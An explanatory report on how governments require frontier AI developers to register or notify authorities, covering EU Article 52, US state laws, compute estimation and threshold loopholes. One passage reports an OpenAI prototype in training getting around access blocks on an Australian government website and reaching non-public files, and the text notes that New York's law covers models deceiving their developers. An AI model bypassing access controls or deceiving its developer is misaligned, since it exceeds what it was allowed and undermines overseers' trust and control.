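# Registering and notifying authorities about large foundation models, and how this fits with a developer's own project governance

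## What registering a foundation model means and which governments require it

Several governments require the companies behind the largest or most widely used AI models to identify themselves or their models to a public authority. In New York, the company puts its name on a state list. In the European Union, it tells the European Commission when a model has crossed a threshold, and in China it submits a service to a regulator before opening it to the public. People tend to call all of these "registration", but their legal effects differ a good deal. Most of the rules are recent. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the laws of New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027.

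### What a foundation model is and how a developer makes one

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a document-search tool may all run on the same model. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the opening section of the state's law, sets three conditions: the model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

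No government in this field is interested in every foundation model. The usual way of picking out the big ones is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training. New York, California and Illinois draw the line at more than 10^26 operations and call a model above it a frontier model. The EU draws its line ten times lower, at 10^25, and presumes that a model above it is a "model with systemic risk". The three states then single out the large frontier developer, a frontier developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. (Summaries of New York's law need checking against the statute. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still attribute to it a condition of $100 million in compute costs and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk. The version of 3 April 2026 has no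 cost condition, and its threshold is fifty people.)

A developer first plans how large the model will be, how much data it will learn from, and how many chips will run for how long. From these figures, the developer can estimate the training compute before training starts. Pre-training comes next and usually takes weeks or months. The model processes a very large body of text, code and often images, repeatedly predicting the next piece. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The resulting model is fluent, but it continues a text more readily than it answers a question.

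Post-training makes the model useful. The developer fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The developer tests the model during and after post-training, and its own staff often work with the model for some time before anyone outside does. The developer can release the model as an app, offer paid access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Most developers keep training a model after release and ship new versions.

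These stages matter legally because the duties begin before release. Under New York's definitions, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training a model with the intention of using that much compute. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can also exceed the threshold during post-training. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give a model to outside testers without deploying it.

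### Why a government wants to know before release

One reason to require registration is that a regulator can't enforce a rule against a company it can't identify. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) point to ordinary corporate registration, in which a company names an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf, making it possible to sue the company. They also note that food facilities and medical device makers register with the US Food and Drug Administration, and that anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year in the EU registers the substance. For AI, they wrote in 2024, governments had to rely on whatever information developers volunteered.

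A few weeks' notice before a model is released gives a government some chance to test it and repair its own systems. Once the model is out, anyone with access can use it to find security flaws, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Early notice is roughly the idea behind the US federal arrangement of June 2026. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers may give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems.

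Harm can also come before release. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around the blocks on an Australian government website and reached files that were not public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the model was a prototype still in training. It obtained no personal details. The government commissioned its review only in September, after OpenAI had reported the breach, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

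The case is strong evidence that unreleased models deserve a government's attention, but weaker evidence for registration. The Australian government already knew who OpenAI was, and it would have learned what happened on 18 June from a prompt incident report, not from an entry on a list. Whether a law requires such a report depends on how it defines an incident. New York's definition covers death or injury, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and the Australian breach probably fits none of these.

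### Registration, notification, filing for review, licence and incident report

Headlines and company memos often use these terms interchangeably. They name different acts with different consequences.

- Registration enters a developer or a model on a list that an authority keeps. A large frontier developer registers in New York by filing a disclosure statement, and the state publishes the names of those who have filed, under the section that appears as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).
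- Notification tells an authority that a legal condition has been met, and the sender does not wait for permission. A provider whose model meets the EU's compute condition must notify the Commission within two weeks, under the European Commission's *Article 52*.
- Filing for review hands an authority documents, or the model itself, to examine. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could sway public opinion.
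- A licence is permission that an authority may refuse, and without it the activity is unlawful. The clear examples lie outside AI: in the United States, holding certain nuclear materials takes a specific licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
- An incident report tells an authority that something has gone wrong. In California a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, one of a defined set of serious events, to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

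Some laws fall between the categories listed above. New York's statute resembles licensing in that it forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the section gives the office no ground for rejecting a complete statement. The statement must include the company's names and addresses, its significant owners and three contact people. The office may ask for more, but the statute itself doesn't require any information about what a model can do. China's procedure is called *bei'an*, which means putting something on record, but it leans towards licensing because a regulator who examines a service before it opens to the public has considerable power to hold it back.

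Confusing these acts leads to practical mistakes, including about penalties. Chip Dispatch presents New York's registration portal alongside fines of $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) explains that those sums are the caps in civil actions by the attorney general over matters such as missing reports and false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's section on registration sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, plus any assessment the developer owes.

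### Which governments have a duty

The table gives the position in December 2026. It leaves out documents that a developer only has to publish on its own website.

| Government | What sets off the duty | What the developer files | With whom | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Model meets, or will meet, 10^25 operations | Notification | European Commission | In force |
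| New York | Large frontier developer active in the state | Disclosure statement; incident and risk reports | Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| California | Frontier developer | Incident reports; risk summaries if large | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| Illinois | Large frontier developer active in the state | Disclosure statement; incident and risk reports | Emergency Management Agency | From 1 January 2027 |
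| US federal | Developer's own choice | Early access to the model | National security agencies | Voluntary |
| China | Public service that could sway opinion | Security assessment; algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration | In force |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations, with further criteria | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force |
| Australia | Frontier AI company operating there | Incident notifications | Planned regulator | Proposed |

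In New York and Illinois, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to register, but it must still report critical safety incidents. California has no register. According to the California Legislature's summary (2025), the state's law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill.

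Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* creates a registration duty nearly identical to New York's, except that Illinois requires renewal every year and New York every two years. Most of the attention has gone to the Act's audit requirement, the first of its kind in a state law. The disclosure statement is due from 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The same firm calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. That description fits the definitions better than the paperwork, since New York and Illinois each require a separate statement, sent to their own agency on their own schedule.

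McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set federal reporting requirements at the same 10^26 threshold the states now use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The June 2026 order that followed gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. In late July, a final version of the framework was reportedly close, but according to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, the open questions still included how voluntary the arrangement is in practice, the review process, and what counts as a frontier model.

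On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced plans for six duties on frontier AI companies, including rapid incident reporting, independent evaluation and published safety frameworks. It has set no date for introducing the legislation, and the announcement includes nothing equivalent to a register of models or developers.

### Company, model or service

The most important practical difference is whether the duty attaches to a company, a model or a service. In New York and Illinois, registration attaches to the company. One disclosure statement covers all of a developer's frontier models, and the developer renews it on a fixed cycle, or sooner if the reported facts change or a model changes owner. In the EU, the duty attaches to the model, so each new model that meets the condition needs its own notification, regardless of the provider's revenue. In China, it attaches to a service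 offered to the public, so a model that a company uses only in-house is not covered. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue offers two models in all these places, each trained with more than 10^26 operations, and runs a public chatbot in China on one of them. It must file one statement in New York and one in Illinois, send two notifications to the Commission, and make a Chinese filing for the chatbot. If its revenue dropped below $500 million, the duty to register in the two states would end the following year, but the European duty would not change. A developer therefore needs to check whether it is covered as a company as well as whether each of its models is covered.

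### What "project governance" means here

Project governance means the plans, approvals, risk assessments, records and named responsibilities that a developer already has because of law, standards or its own policy. The word "governance" on its own usually refers, in this field, to government regulation of companies. Project governance includes training plans with compute budgets and project gates, which are points where work may continue only after a named person has approved it, for example before the main training run or before release. A developer may have built these around a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, or simply because a training run costs too much to start without sign-off.

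The facts in the filings come from these internal processes. The engineers who keep the compute log know when a model is nearing the European threshold, and the finance department knows whether the group passed $500 million last year. Neither is likely to deal with regulators, and two weeks is a short time to get the figures to whoever does if nobody is responsible for passing them on.

The state laws also regulate project governance directly. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a large frontier developer's safety framework (its written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks) must cover ten matters. One is how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, which is in effect a project gate. Another is the internal governance practices that ensure these processes are carried out. Illinois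 goes further by requiring, from 2028, an independent auditor to assess a large developer's internal controls every year, including whether it has designated senior people to carry out the rules and given them the power to do so. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

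## Working out whether a model is covered

In most of these jurisdictions, coverage depends first on training compute. Data centres don't measure this directly, so the developer has to estimate it, preferably before training starts, and then work out which parts of the training job the law counts. Revenue, place of use and number of users also matter, though under the US state laws revenue matters only once the developer has a model above the compute threshold.

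### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, two figures from the training plan are enough for a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. If the model goes through the same data twice, the tokens count twice. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

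The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these, N should be the number of parameters active for each token. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's 10^25 threshold. Using the full trillion would wrongly give 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold.

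The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of the chips' theoretical peak that the training run achieved. Monitoring dashboards often use the same name for the share of time a chip was busy. A chip can be busy 95% of the time while performing 40% of its peak arithmetic, and putting 95% into the formula would then more than double the estimate.

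The Commission accepts either method, or another one, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. It counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training in an 8-bit format doesn't reduce the total.

### What goes into the total

California's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, counts the same work as New York's, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither mentions synthetic data, which is training data written by a model.

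The general rule in the EU guidelines is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If the provider trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the compute spent generating that data counts, including the compute for samples it discards. If it merges existing weights into the model, or starts from them, the compute that produced those weights counts too. It can leave out the compute used for safety testing, for failed experiments whose only benefit was what staff learned, for training reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning), and for training any larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from.

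The simple formula, 6ND, tends to fail for reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a task, and writing each token takes about 2N operations. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one. Generation then takes 20N operations for every 6N of training, so applying 6ND only to the training tokens would miss more than three quarters of the work. The attempts count under the EU's general rule. They probably count in the states too, since they are part of reinforcement learning on any ordinary reading, though the definitions aren't explicit about this.

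The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release, so the compute used for a new version adds to that model's total. A compute log should therefore group entries by pre-training run, including everything built on that run, because grouping them by product name will give the wrong totals.

### A worked example

For a dense model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The hardware method should give roughly the same figure if training takes 66 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, at 40% utilisation. After pre-training, the model is well above the EU threshold and at about a third of the US state threshold.

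The developer then spends 7 × 10^25 operations on post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, above both thresholds. If the developer planned this from the start, it was a frontier developer under the state laws as soon as pre-training began, because the compute a developer intends to use counts toward the threshold.

The EU also has a lower, indicative threshold for treating a model as general-purpose: its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Meeting it alone brings documentation and copyright duties but no duty to notify. The threshold is not decisive, so a model that only transcribes speech is outside the category even at 10^24. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the figure as 10^23 in July 2026.

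| Model | Training compute | General-purpose in the EU (10^23) | Presumed systemic risk in the EU (10^25) | Frontier model in New York, California and Illinois (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Mixture of experts, 50 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, pre-training only | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
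| The same model after post-training | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the estimate in the last row is just 6% too high, the true total is below the states' threshold and the model isn't a frontier model in any of the three. The state definitions contain no margin of error like the Commission's 30%. The same error wouldn't change the EU result, since pre-training alone is 3.6 times the EU threshold.

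Legal interpretation can matter as much as measurement. Suppose 1 × 10^25 of the post-training compute was used to generate synthetic examples for fine-tuning. If the state definitions exclude it, the total falls to 9.6 × 10^25, again below the threshold. A developer this close would be wise to assume it is covered. If a developer wants to stay below the threshold and its estimates could be 10% too low, it should plan for no more than about 9 × 10^25.

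### Modifying someone else's model

Most companies that fine-tune another developer's model stay outside these rules. In the EU, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For the finished 400-billion-parameter model, that means more than 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead: 3.3 × 10^24 if the original is a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is any other general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes companies that exceed these limits as exceptional. If a company does so when modifying a model with systemic risk, the modified model is also classed as having systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission itself.

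The US states have no one-third rule. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. A start-up that uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune someone else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even though the model remains a frontier model.

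### Revenue, place and number of users

The $500 million test counts all of the group's gross revenue, not just revenue from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but had almost no sales would not be one unless a company with high revenue controlled it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that California's legislators had raised the figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

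Coverage also depends on location. New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The EU rules apply once a model is on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. A model kept in-house can still be covered, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. An insurer that trained its own model and used it only to decide European customers' claims could therefore be covered.

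None of these tests covers a small model with a very large audience. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table could have 50 million users and still be far below the 10^25 threshold. In the EU, the Commission can decide to put such a model in the systemic-risk class, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or substitutes such as cost and energy use), the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have high reach once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Even then, the Commission still has to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

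A provider doesn't have to apply Annex XIII to itself, and its systemic-risk duties start only when the Commission informs it that it has decided to designate the model. A provider with 10,000 European business customers should therefore know that number but doesn't have to file anything because of it. Designation on these grounds doesn't look like a priority for the Commission. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research arm had studied reach as a criterion. By February 2026, however, the Commission had moved the systemic-risk criteria down its list for the year, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

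China's test is the most likely to cover a small but popular model. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". China's 2018 rules on security assessments for internet services use the phrase for forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and similar services, and for anything else that gives the public a channel for expression or could move people to act together. The test has no compute threshold or minimum number of users, so a chatbot open to the Chinese public will probably meet it, whatever the size of its model.

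### How many models cross each line

Legislators chose these thresholds when very few models exceeded them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of around 20 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26 at the end of December 2024. By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 above 10^25, six of which had appeared in the previous two months, and two above 10^26. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, by the time the Commission issued its guidelines, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the lower European threshold of 10^23 and another 126 possibly above it.

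Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers would grow. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth they found in past training runs and another forecaster's 3.4-fold, with three times as much weight on the other forecaster's figure. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. They split that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In 2023, for instance, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table shows the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

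| Training compute above | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast ranges contained every actual count for 2020–2023, but this is limited evidence for the method because it was fitted to data from those same years. The 2024 result is somewhat better evidence, since the method predicted 23 models above 10^25 and 24 were found. The forecast probably underestimates the total number of models, because Epoch AI's database includes only notable ones. It could still overestimate the number of regulated models, because it includes models that nobody offers in Europe or the United States.

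Growth like this will add to the Commission's notifications faster than to New York's list, because the EU's duty applies to each model and New York's applies to each company.

### Objections to compute thresholds

A compute threshold is useful only to the extent that training compute reflects what a model can do. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but defends it as practical because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Critics have found several ways a capable model can have a low compute figure.

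Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, is probably the most important gap. Suppose the developer in the example uses its model to write 2 trillion tokens and trains a 40-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the tokens takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations and training on them takes 4.8 × 10^23. The total, about 2.1 × 10^24, is a fiftieth of the parent's and well below the EU line, because the guidelines leave out the parent's own training. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators assume reusing a model in this way reduces the compute needed by up to tenfold. At the full tenfold, the small model would count as 2.1 × 10^25, which is above the line. The gap matters more when a company distils a competitor's model, because that company may never have had to notify anyone, whereas a developer distilling its own model has already had to notify the Commission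 about the parent.

Two companies could also divide the training. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and sells the weights to another, which adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total exceeds 10^25, but the first company never reached that threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute, so neither has a clear duty to notify. If the second company was acting for the first, the Commission attributes all the compute to the first. New York has a similar safeguard, since its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". These rules deal with sham arrangements fairly well but do less about an ordinary sale between unrelated companies.

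Compute used to run a model is harder to account for. A model that reasons for longer before answering can match one trained with far more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and they recommend counting it. But customers determine much of this use after release, so a developer couldn't tell before training whether its model would be covered by a threshold that depended on it. The EU and state thresholds all exclude compute used to run a model.

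Fixed thresholds also become outdated. As chips get cheaper, a threshold covers more models that are no longer close to the most advanced, and as training methods improve, models below it gain capabilities that only models above it used to have. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to spare their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is among the experts who support a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026 but had not committed to an update by April, when tens more models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

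Raising the threshold would shorten the Commission's list, but it would also exempt models that were thought risky enough to include a few years earlier. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves with the largest model to date. A threshold covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would bring in a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit an authority with a fixed staff, but it would suit developers less, because whether they were covered would depend on the size of their competitors' training runs, which is often kept secret. A moving threshold also makes sense only if danger comes from being ahead of other models, because a level of capability that is dangerous in itself stays dangerous after more advanced models appear.

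### Thresholds on the company

Another option is for a law to cover every company that spends more than a set amount a year on developing AI, instead of assessing each model. Such a company would stay in scope even if it distilled a model or moved computation from training to use. Spending is also easier to verify, because auditors already check it, whereas outsiders can only estimate the size of a training run. The drawbacks are that the law would miss a cheap but dangerous model from a small company and would cover a big company's harmless models. The California Legislature acknowledged the first drawback in its 2025 law, stating that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

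The US state laws already combine a model test with a company test, by requiring high compute and, for the heavier duties, high revenue. Revenue is the weaker test because it misses a laboratory that has billions to spend but nothing yet to sell. For a register, a test of company spending seems better, since the register lists companies' names and contacts. It can't replace a model test where the law requires someone to assess a particular model, as EU law does.

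By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. If the threshold moved with the frontier, developers couldn't tell in advance whether they would be covered. The recommendations won't change anyone's duties unless the Legislature passes a new statute, because legislators dropped a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition by regulation.

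## Notifying the European Commission

Once a provider knows that training will take a model past 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the procedure, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the Act that the European Parliament (2026) backed on 16 June, did not change Article 52. The European Commission's consolidated text, dated 27 July 2026, marks the passages the Omnibus changed, and none are in that article.

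### When the two weeks start

The two-week notification period can start before training does. Under Article 52(1), it runs from the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "known" broadly, to cover any case where the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to exceed the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Because training runs are planned and computing power is reserved in advance, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold.

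The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example above should notify within two weeks of settling its training plan, even if the chips won't be ready for another two months. The guidelines don't specify when a draft plan counts as knowledge. The most defensible date is probably the day someone with authority approves the compute budget, because that approval commits the company to the run.

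A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected compute for as long as it works on the model, including after release. Suppose it trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, releases it in March, and in September approves another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The new total will be 1.1 × 10^25, and the two-week notification period starts with the September approval. Since the Commission accepts an error of 30% of the reported figure, the true total could be over the threshold whenever the estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24. The guidelines don't require notification for every estimate in that range. A provider with a careful log and an estimate of 8 × 10^24 has a fair case for waiting, but one with a rough method and an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 should probably notify.

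Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which contains the procedural rules for enforcing the Act against model providers, time limits start on the working day after the event. If a company approved its training plan on Friday 4 December 2026, the notification period would start on Monday 7 December. A cautious company would not rely on the extra weekend and would file by Friday 18 December.

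A provider that had put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Later versions of such a model seem to keep the 2027 deadline, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on one pre-training run as the same model. Providers that were training or planning a model on 2 August 2025 for release after that date did not get this extra time, and the Commission expected them to notify it within two weeks.

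The Commission's reading can be challenged on the ground that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying argues that the duties on model providers therefore presuppose a model on the market, which leaves a gap for models still in internal testing. On a strict version of this view, a model in training couldn't trigger a notification. The Commission avoids this problem by treating a model's "lifecycle" as beginning with the large pre-training run. The wording of Article 52 supports this approach, since "will be met" would add very little if the duty began only at release, when most of the training is over. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

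A provider that plans a European release has little reason to test the argument, because notifying early takes little effort. The gap matters more for a model a developer intends to keep in its own laboratory. The developer appears to owe no notification, however much compute it uses, unless it puts the model on the EU market, and some internal uses count as doing so.

### What to send and how

The notification is short. The provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures (1.1 × 10^26 operations in the worked example) and describes how it made the estimate, including any approximations. The guidelines don't call for test results or a safety plan at this stage.

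According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the provider must send the notification through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents. The same platform takes requests for reassessment, reports of serious incidents and the documents that signatories of the Code of Practice owe the AI Office. The 2026 procedural regulation also requires senders to sign documents with a qualified electronic signature, the EU's strictest grade. Under that regulation, the Commission treats a document as received on the day it sends its acknowledgement, and as not received if it can't open the file or verify the signature. The regulation mainly concerns evaluations and fines, so these formalities may not strictly govern a notification under Article 52. A provider loses little by assuming that they do and arranging its account and signature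 in advance.

The provider can carry on training after notifying the Commission, but it also has heavier duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and the hardware it runs on. According to the guidelines, these duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition. In the worked example, pre-training uses 3.6 × 10^25 operations over 66 days, so at a steady rate the total would pass 10^25 on about day 18. The developer needs to have its risk assessment and security measures under way by then. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it also has deadlines that run from the notification.

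### Arguing that the model carries no systemic risk

Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model meets the compute condition can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments have to be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

The most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished. It also strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability, including the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how the provider selected its data, the training methods, the types of input and output, the tools the model will use, and how much text it can take in at once. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the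 threshold.

The level that counts as "most advanced" isn't fixed, so the argument under Article 52(2) gets easier to make for smaller models as the frontier moves. Kumar and Manning forecast roughly 50 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the end of 2026, and providers could plausibly claim that many of these are well behind the leading models. Article 52(2) therefore partly remedies an outdated threshold, but the process is laborious because each provider has to make the case for each model.

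A provider could instead concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it presents no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports the legal basis for this argument. It treats high capability as necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, because the Act's separate definition also requires a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come from the model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm, and must be able to spread through the products built on the model. The Commission allows the argument in principle, but not in its most natural form, which relies on safeguards the provider has built or plans to build. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. It is hard to imagine another version of the argument working for a capable general-purpose model, except perhaps one with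 very few users and no way to gain more.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the heavier duties continue to apply in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, those duties will have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information used for the decision was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

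Providers submit their arguments against classification with the notification, which is often due before training starts, when they have only forecasts to support them. Article 52 also has no express procedure for a provider that accepted the classification at first but wants to leave the class two years later, after more capable models have appeared.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model under the Annex XIII criteria described above, or if it discovers that the provider should have notified it about the model but didn't. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can prompt an Annex XIII designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The table compares the ways a model can enter the class.

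| How the model enters the class | When the heavier duties start | How the provider can contest it under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider notifies | When the model meets the condition | Arguments sent with the notification |
| Commission designates a model that the provider failed to notify | When the model met the condition, so in the past | No reassessment procedure |
| Commission designates under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months |

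A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model's designation under Article 52(5), but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The provider can first ask six months after the designation. If the Commission reassesses the model and upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months from that decision before asking again. The Commission has to take a request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess, and the article gives it no deadline.

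*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for applying Annex XIII to a small specialist model. ESM3 works with proteins, and its developer trained it with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The paper correctly argues that compute is only one way for a model to qualify and that Annex XIII also covers a model's particular types of input and output. It is harder to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which it must be before the Commission can designate it. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that handle only a narrow set of tasks, such as forecasting weather or simulating physical systems, so the Commission would first have to find that working with proteins involves a wide range of distinct tasks.

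The European Commission is more likely to designate models that work as AI agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision. It has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A provider whose model is just below the compute threshold therefore can't rely on the compute figure alone if it gives the model new tools and more autonomy.

### The public list

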